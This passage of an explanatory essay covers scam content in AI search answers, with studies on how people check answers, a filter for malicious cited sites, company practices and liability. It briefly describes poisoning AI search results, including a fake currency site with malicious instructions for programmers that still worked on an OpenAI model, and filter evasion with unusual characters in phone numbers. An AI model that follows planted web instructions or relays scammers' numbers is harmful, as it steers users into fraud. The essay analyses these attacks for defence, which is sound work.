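A signal that reliably marks doubtful answers could make fraud easier. Readers who learn that unmarked answers are nearly always right have little reason to check them, and an answer containing a fake airline phone number planted by a scammer is unmarked too. To help against fraud, the signal would have to show where the number came from, for example that it appeared on a museum's website and not on the airline's.

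Simple reminders telling the model to be careful did not reliably stop unsafe answers either when *SafeSearch* tested AI systems with unreliable pages.

### Tools that help people check

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each judged 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. They received a whole document, retrieved passages or an AI model's explanation to check the answers against. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

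The overall accuracy of the three groups did not differ significantly, but this hides a large difference in the kinds of mistakes they made. If C is the share of answers that people judged correctly and A is the share that they accepted, then with 30% of answers wrong:

over-reliance rate = (A + 0.3 − C) / 0.6

People accepted 71.5% of answers shown with the whole article, 64.7% of those shown with passages and 86.5% of those shown with explanations. The last two columns below are approximate values calculated from these percentages.

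| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

None of the tools helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Passages made people more likely to reject both right and wrong answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. Explanations led people to accept nearly every answer.

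The best tool therefore depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much each kind of mistake matters. If the same rates held when only 10% of answers were wrong, people with explanations would make about 8 mistakes per 100 answers, compared with 11 for those with the whole article and 16 for those with passages. But 6 of those 8 mistakes would be wrong answers that people accepted, compared with about 2 of the 16 for people with passages. Explanations would be the best choice when all mistakes matter equally, as in a pub quiz, but the worst when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a bank's phone number.

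However, the experiment put the explanations at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. The model still objected to some wrong answers. A model instructed to look for errors might do much better, so the result applies more to one-sided explanations than to AI checkers in general.

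The type of help mattered less for simple facts, such as where a study took place, than for summaries and lists. A refund number is a simple fact, so a single passage from the airline's page would probably be enough to check it, although a passage from a planted page would confirm the scammer's number just as quickly.

### A copilot that wouldn't give the answer

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tried to teach people to check for themselves. Each of their 261 participants used a working search page to research one medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw only links. A second group also saw an AI Overview that the researchers had set to answer the question wrongly. A third group saw the same Overview plus a chatbot, or copilot, that asked questions and suggested ways of judging sources but did not answer the medical question.

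| Search page | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and wrong Overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, wrong Overview and copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The first two rows are good evidence about Overviews themselves. Both groups could search the same web and open the same kinds of pages, yet adding a wrong Overview cut the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points. The list of search results below the false answer didn't keep everyone from being misled.

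The copilot did not clearly offset the Overview's harm to performance. Because the difference between the copilot group and the links-only group was not significant by their strict standard, Bink and colleagues say the two groups performed equally well. But the copilot group scored almost 14 points lower. It scored 9 points higher than the group with only the Overview, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

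People used the copilot willingly, for about three minutes on average, and most who used it did so before searching. This seems to have replaced looking at sources, since fewer than half of the group opened any results. Across all three groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, though this may be because more careful people were more likely to open results.

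Many participants wanted an answer rather than a lesson. One told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others said it had made them think. An experiment with one question would not show any effect on later searches.

Even perfect habits would not have helped everyone. The correct answer to two of the three questions was no, but about twice as many extracts in the results said only yes as said only no. Of the first clicks on either kind of extract, 96.9% went to one that said yes. As expected under the shared-web view, advice to look at more sources works poorly when most of them favor the wrong answer. The experiment also couldn't measure under-reliance, because no group saw a correct Overview.

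### Filtering out dangerous sites

A filter that removes a scam before anyone sees it doesn't depend on how carefully people read. Luo and colleagues built one that works on the user's side, after an AI search system has written its answer. One version gives the answer to the model GPT-4.1 with instructions to filter out harmful content. The other, which did much better, uses an AI agent that also runs a separate detector on the links, repeats the process until it has enough information, and attaches a warning to the original answer.

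With the best detector, which also examines the code of each web page, the defence dealt with 78.3% of the answers that had cited a malicious site without a warning, leaving more than a fifth unchanged. Luo and colleagues estimate that readers lose about 10.7% of the available information as a result. That figure is not the share of harmless sites wrongly flagged.

Their other published score gives some idea of the false alarms. The detector's F1 was 0.822, where:

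F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. With 100% recall, this score would require precision of about 70%, and lower recall would require higher precision. So at most about 30% of the flags in the test were false alarms.

In everyday searches, a much larger share of warnings could be false, because malicious sites are much rarer there. The following count assumes that a filter catches 78.3% of malicious links and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The 1% rate is illustrative.

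| Out of 100,000 links | Test built around malicious sites (6% malicious) | Everyday searches (0.3% malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious links caught | 4,698 | 235 |
| Malicious links missed | 1,302 | 65 |
| Harmless links flagged | 940 | 997 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 19% |

The filter is the same in both columns, but in everyday use four out of five of its warnings would be false. People who see mostly false warnings will learn to ignore them all, including the real ones. Removing the links without a warning avoids that problem, and readers lose little because most answers have other links. If each wrongly removed link wasted one minute of a reader's time, everyday users would lose about four minutes for every malicious link removed. The owner of a small, genuine shop would lose more if the shop disappeared from the answers without explanation.

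Website filters also do little to stop false phone numbers. The false Aldermere helpline appears on a real museum's site, so a detector that looks for imitation login pages would probably miss it. Scammers evade text filters too. According to Globes, the Dark Sourcery attackers put emojis and unusual characters in their phone numbers, which AI systems can still read. A filter would have to convert these characters to plain digits before comparing a number with a list of known frauds.

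### What the companies do

AI companies already check links, label unverified pages and remove fraudulent ones. Li and Aral note that Google also added colour-coded highlights to Gemini to mark statements that other web content supports or contradicts.

Most of the removals came after outsiders reported a problem. Reports help, as Luo and colleagues found after emailing the companies. But one of their attacks, a fake digital currency platform with malicious instructions for programmers, still worked on an OpenAI model with web search when they prepared their conference slides. Removal is also slow compared with how quickly attackers can publish new chats, which is one every ten hours.

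A stricter rule would suit phone numbers better. An assistant could show a company's number only if it had found that number on the company's own domain, and otherwise link to the contact page. In the invented example, 40 false numbers in 1,000 searches led to 24 calls to a scammer. Suppose the rule blocked all 40, but also 100 genuine numbers that the system couldn't confirm. If it took three minutes to find each genuine number on the company's site, users would spend 300 extra minutes in total, or 12.5 minutes for each of the 24 scam calls prevented.

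This safeguard is a much better trade-off than a general warning, because it delays readers only where the evidence is weak and gives them something to do about it. It would fail if scammers got their phone number onto the company's own pages, as some did in 2025 using search adverts.

Companies that scammers impersonate can also help. If Aldermere printed its refund number as text instead of only inside an image, a search system could confirm the number instead of having only the directory's version to read.

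### Who answers for a scam in an answer

Google and OpenAI had only rejected reports of security flaws, though Globes wrote in its headline that the technology companies "deny liability". Neither reply settles whether the company would owe anything to a customer who lost money.

The German ruling against Google over false statements in AI Overviews goes further, though Google is contesting it. A court could apply similar reasoning to a scammer's number presented as Aldermere's, since that is also a false statement. But a traveller would probably have to prove what the answer contained, which is hard when the same question can produce a different answer an hour later. A saved copy of each answer would help both the traveller and the engineers trying to reproduce the fault.

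Liability affects safety by changing which safeguards are worth paying for. Suppose false numbers cost customers $4,800 per 1,000 searches and a filter that stops them costs $500. The filter is worthwhile for society, but a company that bears none of the loss gains only in reputation. If the company had to repay even a fifth of the loss, or $960, the filter would save it money.

Fear of lawsuits could also encourage bad warnings. A company can add "I'm not sure, but" to every answer at almost no cost. Readers then can't use the hedge to tell which answers are wrong. A few participants in the medical experiment suspected that the system hedged to avoid blame. Kim and colleagues note that the draft EU AI Act called for measures against over-reliance, but they advise regulators not to impose blanket rules on how systems express uncertainty until there is more research. Companies would find it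 harder to satisfy a rule with a disclaimer if it required them to test their warnings on users and publish how often people who saw them accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.
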